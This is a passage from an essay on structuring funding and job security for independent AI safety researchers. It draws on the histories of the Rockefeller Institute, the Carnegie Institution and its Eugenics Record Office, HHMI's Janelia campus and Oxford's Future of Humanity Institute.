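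Simon Flexner called the arrangement "a delegation of power such as may never before have existed" in American philanthropy. Corner reports that the trustees respected it and that the research staff were content with it for 43 years. He may have been generous, since the institute's press published his book and he was friends with many of the people in it. But the scientists had the votes, so the arrangement did not depend only on the trustees' goodwill.

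Suppose the founders of Halden endowed an institute on these terms, and Ines wanted to study Halden's safety tests. With two votes out of five, the founders could not strike her project from the budget. Over several years, though, they could choose the nominees for Scientific Director who were least interested in how companies behave. They could also keep the endowment in Halden shares. A damaging report would then reduce the institute's income, and the Scientific Directors would know that when they decided whether to support her.

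### The ladder of posts

In 1907 the directors created the rank of Member, which had no end date, and below it the rank of Associate Member, which lasted five years and was renewable. Unlike a Member at Princeton, a Rockefeller Member was a senior scientist with a permanent job. The 1937 pamphlet sets out the full ladder and names everyone on it:

| Post | Length of appointment in 1937 | Number of people |
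|---|---|---|
| Member | No limit | 22, plus 2 retired |
| Associate Member | A term of years (five under the 1907 rules) | 12 |
| Associate | A term of years | 33 |
| Assistant | Up to one year | 54 |
| Fellow | Up to one year, renewable for a limited period | 6 |

About one in six of the working scientists had a permanent post, and nearly half had appointments of a year or less.

Junior researchers could be promoted, but they had no guarantee of it. Hideyo Noguchi, a young Japanese bacteriologist, joined in 1904, became an Associate Member in 1907 and later reached the top rank. Samuel Meltzer, a physiologist, had left Germany because he was Jewish and could not hope for a professorship there. He joined at 53 on a half-time stipend of $1,000 a year and became a Member within three years.

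Most of the others would have had to leave. In 1937 there were 105 people in the lower ranks, and if a typical Member served for 25 years, fewer than one permanent post would open each year. Many did well elsewhere, and scores became university professors. Some had come only to learn a research method.

The institute required its scientists to work for it full time and banned other paid work. It also owned whatever they discovered or invented and promised to use it for the public good. An AI safety institute could similarly ban its researchers from consulting for AI developers, but they might still hope to work for one later.

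A Rockefeller Member got long-term security from the institute itself, whereas a visitor relies on a university elsewhere for it. An Associate Member had five years, long enough to finish a large study and follow it up. If Ines had such a post, she could report on Halden's latest model and then check whether the company behaved better with the next two. When someone left Rockefeller, the equipment and colleagues remained, so others could continue the work.

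The drawback was that the institute tied up money in people it could not easily replace. If it chose a Member poorly, it had to keep that person until they retired or left, whereas the Institute for Advanced Study can correct a poor choice of visitor within months.

Its juniors also had less freedom than Princeton's visitors to choose their subjects. Simon Flexner let senior scientists run their own research, but an Assistant worked in somebody else's laboratory and could lose the post within a year. There, Ines would depend less on Halden and more on the head of her laboratory, which would help her only if the head did not need Halden's goodwill. She would also have fewer places to go when her post ended than a young pathologist in 1910, who could look to universities, hospitals and health departments.

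The institute had almost no formal teaching for its first half century. Simon Flexner thought this was an advantage because he could hire brilliant foreigners who might not have succeeded as professors. But by the 1950s universities had become strong rivals. In the foreword to Corner's book, Detlev Bronk, the institute's president, wrote that a university career had become more desirable than one at a research institute without graduate students. The institute began admitting graduate students in 1955 and is now Rockefeller University. Its experience supports Feynman's complaint about institutes without students, even though the Rockefeller scientists had always had experiments to keep them busy.

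### Ludlow and the Mackenzie King study

Little of the institute's medical research threatened Rockefeller's business. Research on strikes and trade unions was a greater threat to him, and he paid for it through a separate charity, the Rockefeller Foundation. New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 to promote "the well-being of mankind throughout the world", and by March 1914 Rockefeller had given it $100 million.

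The family had first asked Congress for a charter, and many politicians were suspicious of so much private power. *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013) reports that in 1911 the Rockefellers offered to let a majority of a group of outsiders veto new trustees. The group would have consisted of the US President, the Chief Justice, the leaders of both houses of Congress and the presidents of five universities. The charter bill passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate. The family then went to New York State, which granted a charter without the veto.

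The Foundation had no equivalent of the Scientific Directors. The same trustees held the money and decided what research to pay for. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The first meeting of the Board of Trustees is held May 22* records that Rockefeller never attended a board meeting. His son, however, was president, and Gates, Murphy and Simon Flexner were trustees.

The Rockefellers also controlled the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, whose coal miners went on strike in 1913. On 20 April 1914 state militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of strikers and their families at Ludlow, and women and children were among the dead. The attack set off ten days of violence across the surrounding coalfields in which at least 53 people died, according to Kirk Hallahan, who studied the Rockefellers' publicity work after the strike.

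That October the Foundation hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian minister of labour and later prime minister, to study industrial relations. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1913-14* (1915) describes him as unusually well qualified because he had experience of settling labour disputes and was responsible for a Canadian law on the subject. The trustees wanted him to find the causes of industrial unrest by collecting experience from many countries, not to judge "the merits of any particular controversy".

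A federal inquiry into labour unrest, the US Commission on Industrial Relations, was already at work under the lawyer Frank Walsh. It sent the Foundation long lists of questions and called its officers to public hearings in January 1915. The commission's staff then drew up a report that attacked both the King study and the Foundation itself. The main objections were:

- Rockefeller, his son and the people they appointed had complete control of the Foundation. Most of the trustees were on the payroll of Rockefeller or his foundations, and could lose their positions at any time.
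- The Foundation had invested much of its money in the large corporations that dominated American industry, and its policies would inevitably reflect their interests.
- The original letter inviting King to help said that Rockefeller and Jerome Greene, the Foundation's secretary, wanted him in their "purely corporate capacity" as owners and directors of large industries. The staff concluded that the study was meant to serve Rockefeller's business and was part of a campaign against trade unions.
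- King had said that he would never publish his findings about Colorado.

The letter and King's refusal to publish are the most damaging evidence. The letter does not prove that King would reach false conclusions, and he may have thought that a promise of secrecy would help him settle the dispute. But readers could not check what he had found about the company whose owners had hired him. The other objections show that the trustees had a motive and an opportunity to favour the company, but not that they did.

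The staff wanted Congress to require federal charters for large foundations with several purposes. The charters would limit the foundations' size, define their powers exactly and open their accounts to inspection. Trustees would have to agree unanimously on any new line of work and give Congress six months' notice. The staff would have liked to abolish foundations with unlimited purposes, but could not find a legal definition that would separate them from other charities. The proposed rules might have exposed a conflict of interest sooner, but they would also have given politicians an early chance to attack research they disliked.

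The Foundation published its answers to the commission's questions. In its annual report, it said that the commission had worried mainly about how foundations might abuse their power, not about anything this one had done. That was a fair reply to some broader claims, but it didn't answer the objection to the King study. The trustees had cited the conflict in Colorado as a reason for the research, yet their terms kept the study from judging who was right there, so the public could not learn from it whether the Rockefellers' company was to blame.

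King continued to work for the family. At Rockefeller Jr.'s request he designed a scheme in which employees elected representatives to deal with managers, and the Colorado company adopted it. In 1925 the Helena Independent, a Montana newspaper, reported that about 1,000 companies had introduced similar schemes. Organised labour opposed them as "company unions" meant to replace real ones. The newspaper called a new report the first impartial appraisal of King's plan, about ten years after he drew it up. King may have improved the miners' conditions, but he was advising the owner while he was supposed to be studying the problem for a charity.

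The Foundation had meanwhile backed away from economic research. Before hiring King, it had asked five experts, led by the Harvard economic historian Edwin Gay, whether to set up an economics institute. In August 1914 they recommended a year's trial. The trustees discussed the plan in October but took no action, partly because King had already started. After the public attacks they were reluctant to return to the subject, and the Foundation concentrated on medicine and public health for the rest of the decade. In the 1920s Rockefeller charities again supported social research, mostly by paying universities and other outside bodies to do it. A funder that drops a subject after a scandal can harm a researcher like Ines as much as one that censors her report.

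### What a second board could have changed

If the Foundation had set up two boards as the institute did, a group of economists could have chosen the investigator and set the terms. They could have picked someone who did not also advise the Rockefellers, and insisted that the findings on Colorado be made public. Gay's committee could only advise, and the trustees were free to choose King.

But the committee had not asked to study Colorado either. Four of its members wanted to start with prices and the fifth with profit-sharing. Both were reasonable subjects for economists, and much less awkward for the Rockefellers. Researchers who control their own agenda can investigate a donor, but they may not want to.

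Scientists can also have their own ties to the donor. Rockefeller had endowed Simon Flexner's institute, and in 1914 Flexner sat on the Foundation's executive committee alongside Rockefeller's son. Greene had been the institute's first business manager before he became the Foundation's secretary. These ties don't show that either man altered research to suit the family. An AI safety institute would still need to check whether its scientific directors held shares in AI developers, advised them or hoped to work for them, as well as whether its donors sat on the board.

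The two boards protected the medical scientists. Trustees could not force them to drop basic research for something more practical, or dismiss a bacteriologist whose work they found dull. But Rockefeller had already chosen medicine as the field, and nobody expected medical scientists to investigate Standard Oil. If an AI developer's founders endowed a safety institute, they could limit it just as effectively by defining its field as the mathematics of AI. To prevent this, the founding contract would need to define the field to cover the conduct of developers, including the donors' own company.

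## The Carnegie Institution of Washington

Andrew Carnegie let his trustees choose the fields his institution would work in, whereas Rockefeller had chosen his institute's field himself. In 1901 Carnegie sold his steel company to the banker J. P. Morgan for $480 million, and in January 1902 he gave $10 million to found the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which could support research in any subject. Carnegie Science, as the Institution now calls itself, notes that this equalled Harvard's endowment. Carnegie had first considered a national university in the capital, but he feared it would weaken existing universities. Instead he wanted "to discover the exceptional man in every department of study", inside or outside universities, and let him make research his life's work. The deed of gift appears in the Institution's *Year Book No. 1* (1903).

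Carnegie paid in bonds of the United States Steel Corporation, which had absorbed his own company. They earned 5%, or $500,000 a year, and the trustees still held all of them in 1907. A bond pays the same interest whether profits rise or fall, as long as the borrower can pay, so a report that hurt US Steel's profits would have cost the Institution less than if it had held shares. The founders of AI developers mostly have shares to give.

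Carnegie took no seat on the board. He let the trustees change the rules for spending the money if two-thirds of them agreed and they kept to his general purpose. He told them this was the most important clause in the deed, because nobody was wise enough to legislate for the next generation. The clause left them free to move away from his plan for exceptional individuals, which they did within a few years.

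### How the grants worked

A committee of seven trustees, which ran the Institution between board meetings, spent most of 1902 asking for advice. It wrote to nearly a thousand scientists and other prominent people and appointed 18 panels of experts. Within two years, the Institution had received 1,042 applications in 33 fields. Some of the experts stood to gain from their advice. The Institution later paid for projects that eight of them had hoped to carry out. One was George Ellery Hale, who sat on the astronomy panel and then became director of the Institution's solar observatory, its most expensive project by 1907. Hale was an outstanding astronomer and may well have been the right choice. But a funder in a field as small as AI safety would also find that most people qualified to advise it wanted some of the money.

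The trustees approved $200,000 for grants in the first full year. One of the earliest awards was $1,000 to Hideyo Noguchi and Simon Flexner for work on snake venom, before both men moved to the Rockefeller Institute. The committee preferred to pay a person for a stated purpose rather than support a whole university. The money bought help, books, instruments and materials, and the Institution owned whatever equipment it paid for. Recipients had to report on their methods and results. The Institution also appointed Research Assistants, for renewable one-year terms, to carry out investigations it assigned.

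The committee saw the grants as a way of finding talent. It would give many promising people a little money under supervision and expect the weaker ones to drop out. When it found a genius, it would provide the best equipment available.

From the end of 1904, every application went to the president, who made a recommendation, and the committee decided. The institution's *Year Book No. 6* (1908) lists 28 "minor grants" for 1907, worth about $64,000 in total. Half were for less than $2,000. The smallest was $250, and the largest was $13,150 for a guide to the world's medical literature. Grants of this size could pay for a professor's instruments or assistant, but few would have supported someone with no other income.

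### Why Woodward preferred departments

Robert Woodward, a mathematician and former dean at Columbia University, was president from 1904 to 1920. According to Carnegie Science, he concluded that scattering small grants across the country was inefficient and made it hard to hold anyone accountable for the money.

Luther Burbank, a celebrated plant breeder in California, gave him good reason to think so. Burbank was the kind of exceptional man outside the universities whom Carnegie had hoped to find, and the Institution paid him $10,000 a year. It wanted a scientific account of how he produced his new plants, so it sent a biologist to interview him. But Burbank was busy with his business and admirers, and Woodward reported that Burbank had limited time to explain where his plants had come from.

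Woodward also pointed out that money spent on departments bought buildings and instruments that the Institution could keep using, whereas most small grants left it with nothing it could use or sell. His successor, John Merriam, added in *The Carnegie Institution of Washington* that many important problems had become so complicated that only groups working together could study them effectively. The committee had already written in 1902 that nobody working alone could deal thoroughly with the largest problems.

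Woodward therefore built up departments with salaried staff, such as a laboratory for studying rocks under heat and pressure. For proven investigators who stayed at universities, he favoured long-term "research associateships". The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later won a Nobel Prize, held one. Associates answered to the Institution for this work rather than to their universities.

The trustees did not accept the plan at once, but Woodward kept cutting the number of grants. In 1907 the Institution moved nearly $19,000 set aside for individuals into its large projects, which received about $520,000 that year, compared with some $80,000 for minor grants, associates and assistants. The number of active grants fell from 75 in 1905 to 32 in 1909. Carnegie liked the results and gave another $2 million in 1907 and $10 million in 1911. The 1914 budget, published in the Institution's year book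 for 1913, still included $94,900 for grants, next to $689,645 for the departments. Later presidents ended outside grants altogether.

### The case for keeping the grants

John Shaw Billings, a surgeon and librarian who chaired the board from 1903 until his death in 1913, had urged Carnegie from the beginning to support exceptional individuals. Grants let the Institution try out many people cheaply and drop those whose work was disappointing. They also fitted Carnegie's wish to strengthen universities, because they let professors stay with their students instead of leaving to join one of the Institution's departments.

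Woodward's own report for 1907 contains some of the best evidence for the grants. Of the 38 volumes the Institution published that year, 21 came from research supported by minor grants. The comparison somewhat overstates the grants' success, because several departments were still putting up buildings and a count of volumes doesn't measure quality. The grants also looked cheap because other employers were paying most of the recipients' salaries. Still, a modest sum clearly could help someone who already had a job and a laboratory finish a substantial piece of work.

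Few AI safety researchers have such a secure post. A small grant would pay for extra computing or an assistant, but it would not protect Ines if Halden stopped funding her employer. Like today's short AI safety grants, a grant that replaced her salary would protect her only until it ended.

### Paying people where they are or employing them together

Suppose a donor can support ten researchers like Ines. If the donor pays them at ten different universities and nonprofits, Halden would have to pressure ten employers to silence them all. A bad manager would harm only one of them. But each researcher would have to find computing power, negotiate access to models and hire a lawyer separately, and the donor could do little for Ines if her university preferred to keep Halden's donations.

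If the donor employed all ten at one institute, they could share computers and legal help and check each other's work. As at the Rockefeller Institute, colleagues could continue Ines's work after she left. Her employer would also have no other business with Halden to protect. But all ten would depend on one director and one board. If the director lost interest in how developers behave, or the institute ran out of money, the donor would lose the whole programme.

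Woodward's associateships combined parts of both. A similar five- or ten-year award would suit a tenured professor, but Ines would first have to find a university willing to host her.

Either way, someone has to choose which subjects to support, and Woodward chose cautiously. When critics complained that the physical sciences got too much of the money, he answered that it was wise to pursue mainly research "which meet[s] with approval, rather than opposition, from contemporary society". The Institution had a secure income and did not need public approval to survive, but Woodward sought it anyway. Under such a president, Ines would have trouble getting support for a study of Halden if the public admired the company. Approval was also a poor guide to quality, because many respectable people approved of eugenics.

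### The Eugenics Record Office

Eugenics was a movement to change human populations by controlling who had children. Charles Davenport, a zoologist, was one of its American leaders. The Institution had supported his research on heredity in plants and animals at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, since its early years. In 1910 he opened the Eugenics Record Office there with money from Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate. The office collected family records to trace how traits passed from parents to children, including eye colour and some diseases as well as behaviour and intelligence.

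Harriman paid for the office until the end of 1917 and then gave it to the Carnegie Institution with an endowment of $500,000, according to *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*, from the online archive of DNALC, a teaching centre at Cold Spring Harbor. The gift gave the office a rich, respected owner and its own capital, which at 5% would have provided $25,000 a year.

Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office under Davenport, campaigned for immigration restrictions and the compulsory sterilisation of people he considered unfit. According to *When racism was a science* in The New York Times, the Immigration Act of 1924 effectively shut out Eastern Europeans, Jews, Arabs and East Asians, and thousands of Americans were sterilised. Laughlin later accepted an honorary degree from the University of Heidelberg in Nazi Germany. An institute that pays people to study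 AI developers would also hope to influence laws, and such influence does much more harm when it rests on bad research.

The Institution had owned the office for 17 years before a formal review condemned it. In 1935 a panel convened by the Institution concluded that the eugenics research lacked scientific merit, according to *Statement on Eugenics Research*, an apology from the Institution's president (Isaacs, 2020). The New York Times describes an independent review in the late 1930s that found the office unfit to do scientific research on humans, because its staff were biased and relied heavily on anecdotes. There may have been two reviews, since Truman State University, which holds Laughlin's papers, lists notes he prepared for an advisory committee and tentatively dates them to 1938 or 1939.

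Davenport, the office's founder, had retired in 1934, the year before the panel reported. His departure may have made the office easier to criticise, though the timing could be a coincidence. The Institution still took more than four years to act fully on the verdict. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who became its president in 1939, made Laughlin retire and withdrew the office's funding. The office became the Genetics Record Office on 1 July, according to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, and closed on 31 December. The Institution did not end all its eugenics research until 1944.

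### Whether insulation improved the research

The Eugenics Record Office was protected from outside pressure for 22 years, and its research was still bad. People who want to endow independent researchers often assume that such protection will lead to better work. Outside pressure may even have helped to end the office. The New York Times reports that public discomfort with eugenics and Nazism turned people against it around the time it closed.

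The endowment did not create the problem, though. Isaacs writes that the American scientific mainstream openly supported the Institution's eugenics work. Harriman had paid for the office before the Institution did, and other wealthy donors had contributed. If the Institution had asked leading biologists to review the office in 1920, they might well have praised it. The endowment mattered more later, when scientific opinion had changed, because the office could continue without persuading a new funder that its methods were sound.

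The same security also allowed good work that took years. By September 1907 the Institution's scientists had sailed nearly 50,000 miles around the Pacific in a hired ship, the *Galilee*, measuring the Earth's magnetism. They found that existing charts gave compass directions up to five degrees wrong along some main shipping routes. An error of five degrees would put a ship almost nine miles off course after a hundred miles. The US Navy put the new measurements into a chart for sailors that May.

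Nobody powerful wanted to stop the *Galilee*, so the survey is evidence for steady funding rather than for protection against critics. Its mistakes were also easier for other people to find than those of eugenics. Any navigator could check the chart against the sky, but readers of Laughlin's conclusions could not easily find out whether a fieldworker had described a stranger's grandmother fairly. Ines's report on Halden is more like the chart, because anyone with the records can check the release date against the test dates. Her colleagues' forecasts of what AI might do in twenty years are much harder to check, and an endowed institute could keep producing bad ones for a long time.

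### What an outside review would need

An AI safety institute could guard against this by having outsiders review its research methods about every five years. Reviewers from the same small circle of researchers and donors might share the institute's mistakes, as biologists in 1920 probably would have shared Davenport's. The reviewers should therefore include people who doubt the institute's basic assumptions, along with specialists in statistics or experimental design who have no stake in the field.

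Halden would have an obvious interest in such reviews. If it could nominate reviewers, or if the reviewers had to approve Ines's report before she published it, the review would become a way to control what she publishes. The reviewers should judge a body of finished work, and no developer should choose or pay them.

The institute should also publish the verdict and set a date by which its board must either act on it or publicly explain why it disagrees. Otherwise the board could keep a discredited programme open for years, as the Carnegie trustees did.

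## The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the effect of longer funding

The histories of the Rockefeller and Carnegie institutions can't show how much a secure post improves research, because both hired people who might have done well anywhere. Economists have tried to measure the effect at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity founded in 1953. HHMI supports about 300 biomedical researchers, called investigators, most of whom run laboratories at American universities. Like the Carnegie Institution's research associates, they stay at their own institutions while an outside funder pays for their research.

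### People or projects

Most American biologists depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Its standard grant, the R01, pays for a project whose aims the applicant sets in advance. HHMI chooses people instead. It judges the quality of their past science, lets them change subject, and tells them to take risks, according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*.

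*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI appointments with NIH grants. In the period it studied, an HHMI appointment lasted five years and a typical NIH grant about three. HHMI was lenient at the first review, so an investigator whose early experiments failed could usually carry on, while NIH reviewers were much less forgiving of failure. HHMI investigators who lost their appointments got money to wind down their work.

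HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing its investigators with biologists in general would be misleading. The economists instead compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on NIH funding. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their record up to that point, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators. Then they compared how much each group's output changed. For example, if the investigators had gone from one highly cited paper each to four, and the prizewinners from one to three, the estimated effect of HHMI would be one extra paper per scientist.

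Judging by the comparison, HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and nearly twice as many in the most cited 1%. They also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their papers' keywords were newer and differed more from those of their earlier work, which suggests that they moved into new subjects.

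The investigators' changes of subject are better evidence that they took more risks than their extra flops are. Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign of bolder research, since a committee that had merely spotted rising stars should not have got more flops. But the investigators published 39% more papers and 35% more flops, so the share of flops hardly changed. They seem to have published more of everything, especially very successful papers.

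Selection could still explain part of the result. HHMI's judges may have known about promising unpublished work, and no weighting of past publications can correct for that. HHMI also gave its investigators generous budgets and a famous name, which help attract good students and perhaps citations. The study measured the effect of the whole package, so a donor can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from the two extra years.

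The extra years of HHMI funding may not have mattered much. NIH approved 5,467 R01 grants in 2015, and 80% ran for four or five years, according to *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*. A biologist with one of those grants had funding for almost as long as an HHMI investigator in the 1990s, but still had to propose a project in advance and persuade reviewers afterward that it had gone well.

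### How renewal discourages risk

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) found that NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, after adjusting for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. This held for all four measures of risk: how extreme the results were, how much the work disrupted its field, how far the investigator had moved from earlier research, and how much the work differed from what others in the field were doing. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

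A scientist who expects such a penalty has good reason to choose a low-risk project, even with a fairly long grant. An AI safety institute could make the same mistake if it funded researchers for five years and then renewed only those with an impressive list of papers.

NIH has tried to loosen its rules. One newer award extended the usual support from four years to five and dropped the requirement to follow aims set in advance. *From improvised to intentional* reports that holders of this award win renewal nearly 80% of the time. The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, gave some early-career researchers two years on top of the usual five, and the share who won a second R01 rose by nearly 40%, to almost 35%. These awards may have gone to stronger applicants in the first place. The figures also measure whether researchers kept their funding, which cautious scientists can do as well as bold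 ones.

### What professors do after tenure

Tenure gives researchers more security than any grant. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tracks 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. On average, they published more each year until just before tenure. Afterward, they kept up roughly that rate in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but published less in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science.

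Only a tiny fraction of scholars stopped publishing after tenure, which counts against the strongest versions of Feynman's and Hamming's complaint about secure scholars. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic, and nearly all continued with at least one old one. Their papers also became more novel, as measured by how unusually they combined earlier work, but fewer of them reached the most cited 5% in their subfield. This is roughly what one would expect if people used their security to try things that often don't work.

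The evidence that tenure caused this is weaker. Tripodi and colleagues compared the professors with people from similar doctoral programmes who moved to Europe, joined government laboratories or did not get tenure. None of these groups had the same sudden change in publication rates. But novelty rose without an obvious break in the year of tenure, so age or a growing reputation might account for some of the increase. The main sample also leaves out everyone who failed to get tenure, and they may have taken the biggest risks.

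HHMI investigators wrote more highly cited papers after their appointment, whereas professors wrote fewer after tenure. This may be because HHMI gave its investigators money as well as security and continued to review them. Professors may also work unusually hard in the years before a tenure decision, which would make the years afterwards look worse.

A long grant may have little effect on researchers without job security. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked a representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length would change their research. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. An untenured researcher whose risky project fails still has to find a job when the grant ends, however long it was.

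These were answers to a hypothetical question, and people may behave differently with real money. The professors also valued a 1% larger grant nearly four times as highly as a 1% longer one. Most of them probably had a university salary with or without the grant. A researcher who would have no income without the post might value the extra time more.

Myers and Tham also found that longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed, though the effect was small. This is good for a biologist who would otherwise rush an experiment, but it could be bad for Ines, whose report on Halden is urgent.

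### Janelia

In 2006 HHMI opened its own research campus, Janelia, outside Washington. It had considered funding 60 more investigators at universities instead. Woodward had faced the same choice at Carnegie, between scattered researchers and a single institution. Gerald Rubin, Janelia's first director, and Erin O'Shea, who later led HHMI, explain in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* that HHMI chose the campus because it wanted biologists to work next to the people who built their microscopes and software.

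Janelia appointed its laboratory heads, called group leaders, for six years at first and reviewed them for reappointment every five years after that, according to HHMI's *Current Scientific Competitions*. Group leaders had no formal teaching duties and little administrative work. HHMI paid for all their research, so they did not apply for outside grants. In return, they had to do experiments themselves and limit their groups to six other people. Many recruits gave up tenure elsewhere to join.

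Some scientists became cautious even though these conditions removed most of the usual reasons for caution. Rubin and O'Shea write that without pressure from management there was a "slow, steady drift" towards a more conventional institution, in which people protected successful programmes and recorded their individual achievements. They partly blame the job market, since nearly everyone at Janelia would eventually need a post elsewhere, and other employers reward scientists for papers on which their own names are prominent. Rubin and O'Shea were defending a plan that gave managers more control, but their account is more believable because they were also admitting a weakness in an institution they had run.

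Their plan had three main parts:

- Each research area would last 15 years and then end, with a new one starting about every five years. If Janelia had succeeded by then, universities could take over the subject, and if it had failed, it should give up.
- Outside scientists would compete to propose new areas. HHMI advertised one with a budget of about $250 million over the 15 years.
- Janelia would hire more people very early in their careers, for five years and then another five if they passed a review.

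After ten years, early-career group leaders could compete for a "transfer ticket" that would let them move to a university as HHMI investigators. Those who did not win one would get two years of transitional funding, worth roughly $1.5 million. Senior group leaders had seven-year terms, renewable once, and could get transitional funding equal to about three years of their budget. In its 2025–26 competition, Janelia still offered new group leaders up to ten years, with a review at five. They could employ two scientists in the first five years and four in the second five.

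The transitional money could help an AI safety researcher more than a few extra years would. If Ines could take two years of salary and computing costs to her next employer, a university could hire her at little immediate expense, and she would have less reason to worry about what Halden thought of her. Similarly, HHMI's university investigators who have passed at least two reviews can ask for up to five years of reduced support when their appointments end, according to HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*.

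Another way to weaken the pressure of renewal is to make most researchers leave after the same number of years. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory, one of the institutions Janelia studied, gives group leaders five years, almost always followed by a final four. About 15% get open-ended posts in return for taking on administrative work. Janelia's *Models of Inspiration* reports a belief that the uniform limit reduces competition inside the laboratory. The arrangement could also protect critics, because a director who almost always grants the second term would find it harder to quietly deny it to someone who had annoyed a donor. But most researchers would still have to look for another job in their ninth year.

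Janelia is expensive to copy. A budget of $250 million over 15 years is nearly $17 million a year, for 13 to 15 group leaders and their teams. At a spending rate of 4%, paying for that would require an endowment of more than $400 million. AI safety researchers don't need fish tanks or electron microscopes, but some need a great deal of computing power.

In June 2026 Janelia announced that it would concentrate on *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish whose whole brain scientists can watch at work, and on AI tools to analyse the images. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reported that Janelia's leaders expected the number of scientists working on the fish to rise from about 10 to 100 or more. Rubin called the plan "a big, risky bet". McMurray's *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (2026) reported that Janelia is also closing two programmes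 and phasing out research on rodents. Janelia gave the affected scientists three years' notice and transitional support, but some who had to close their laboratories said they felt betrayed.

Because HHMI pays for everything at Janelia, its scientists don't have to please grant reviewers, but they depend on one employer's choice of subject. An endowed AI safety institute could likewise end its work on developers' conduct, perhaps for good scientific reasons or because its donors found the work embarrassing. Three years' notice would let Ines finish most of what she had started, but she would have no say in the decision.

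### One year, three years or seven

These studies counted papers, citations, new subjects and renewals. None of them measured whether researchers became more willing to criticise a powerful company. Ines's report on Halden might score badly on all four counts, since it would use a simple comparison of dates and other scientists might never cite it. Her risk also differs from that of a biologist who tries a bold experiment and may be wrong, because she could be right and still lose her chance of a job at Halden.

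The evidence can still help an institute decide how long its posts should last, although none of the studies directly compared posts of one, three and seven years. A one-year post is too short for most research that might fail. If Ines spends six months on a new way to detect skipped tests and it doesn't work, she will have little to show the next employer, so she will probably pick something safer. A year would suit a tenured professor or someone finishing a nearly complete study.

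Three years, about the length of the NIH grants that HHMI outperformed, is enough time for one substantial project and for checking whether Halden keeps its promises over several releases. But Ines would probably start looking for work early in the third year, so an institute offering three-year posts should decide on renewal by the end of the second year and should not count an honest negative result against her.

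With seven years of funding, Ines could abandon a failed project and start another. HHMI now funds its investigators for about as long, but most of them also have a university's support. The findings on tenure suggest that seven years alone might not make her much bolder, so the institute should add two years of funding that she could take elsewhere.

Longer posts also mean fewer researchers. A budget for 70 years of salary could fund 70 people for one year, 23 for three years or 10 for seven. With only ten posts, each bad appointment would use up a tenth of the budget. A review in the fourth year would limit the damage, but it would also give anyone who disliked her report on Halden a chance to remove her. The reviewers should judge only whether her methods were sound, and she should get the two years of money even if they decide against her.

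## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford gave AI risk researchers something like the Institute for Advanced Study. From 2005 to 2024, it employed researchers who did not have to teach, and philanthropists paid most of its costs. The university closed it even though much of its biggest grant was unspent.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI to study the long-term future of humanity, including what he called existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Few academics worked on the subject at the time. FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which later decided whether FHI could hire.

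### Who paid

James Martin, a technology entrepreneur and writer, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, according to Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*. A small part of it was enough to employ a few people at FHI for three years. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who joined in January 2006 and stayed until the end, wrote FHI's final report. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives these as the main sums:

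| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift created | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, for work on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
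| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest in the Philosophy Faculty's history. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million up front and set aside the rest for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's own grant record, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives a slightly higher maximum, spread over three years, and confirms that part of it depended on successful hiring. By early 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million, or roughly £9.5 million.

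Nick Beckstead investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, and FHI's list of its key papers includes one he wrote in 2015. As with the Carnegie Institution's expert panels, the people best placed to judge the work were close to the people who did it.

### Two or three years at a time

FHI gave most researchers contracts of two or three years, compared with five for an Associate Member at the Rockefeller Institute. Sandberg explains that it was practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people without having to keep those who did not fit. He estimates that about 30% were offered an extension. He also thinks the short contracts attracted people who loved the work and deterred careerists. The contracts must also have deterred people with families to support or a tenured post to give up.

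In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Shortly before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors. A Research Scholars Programme, started in 2018, gave young researchers two years to explore. But FHI had to fit salaries into Oxford's pay scales, and academics from outside the institute sat on some of its appointment panels. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy.

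### What the researchers did with their freedom

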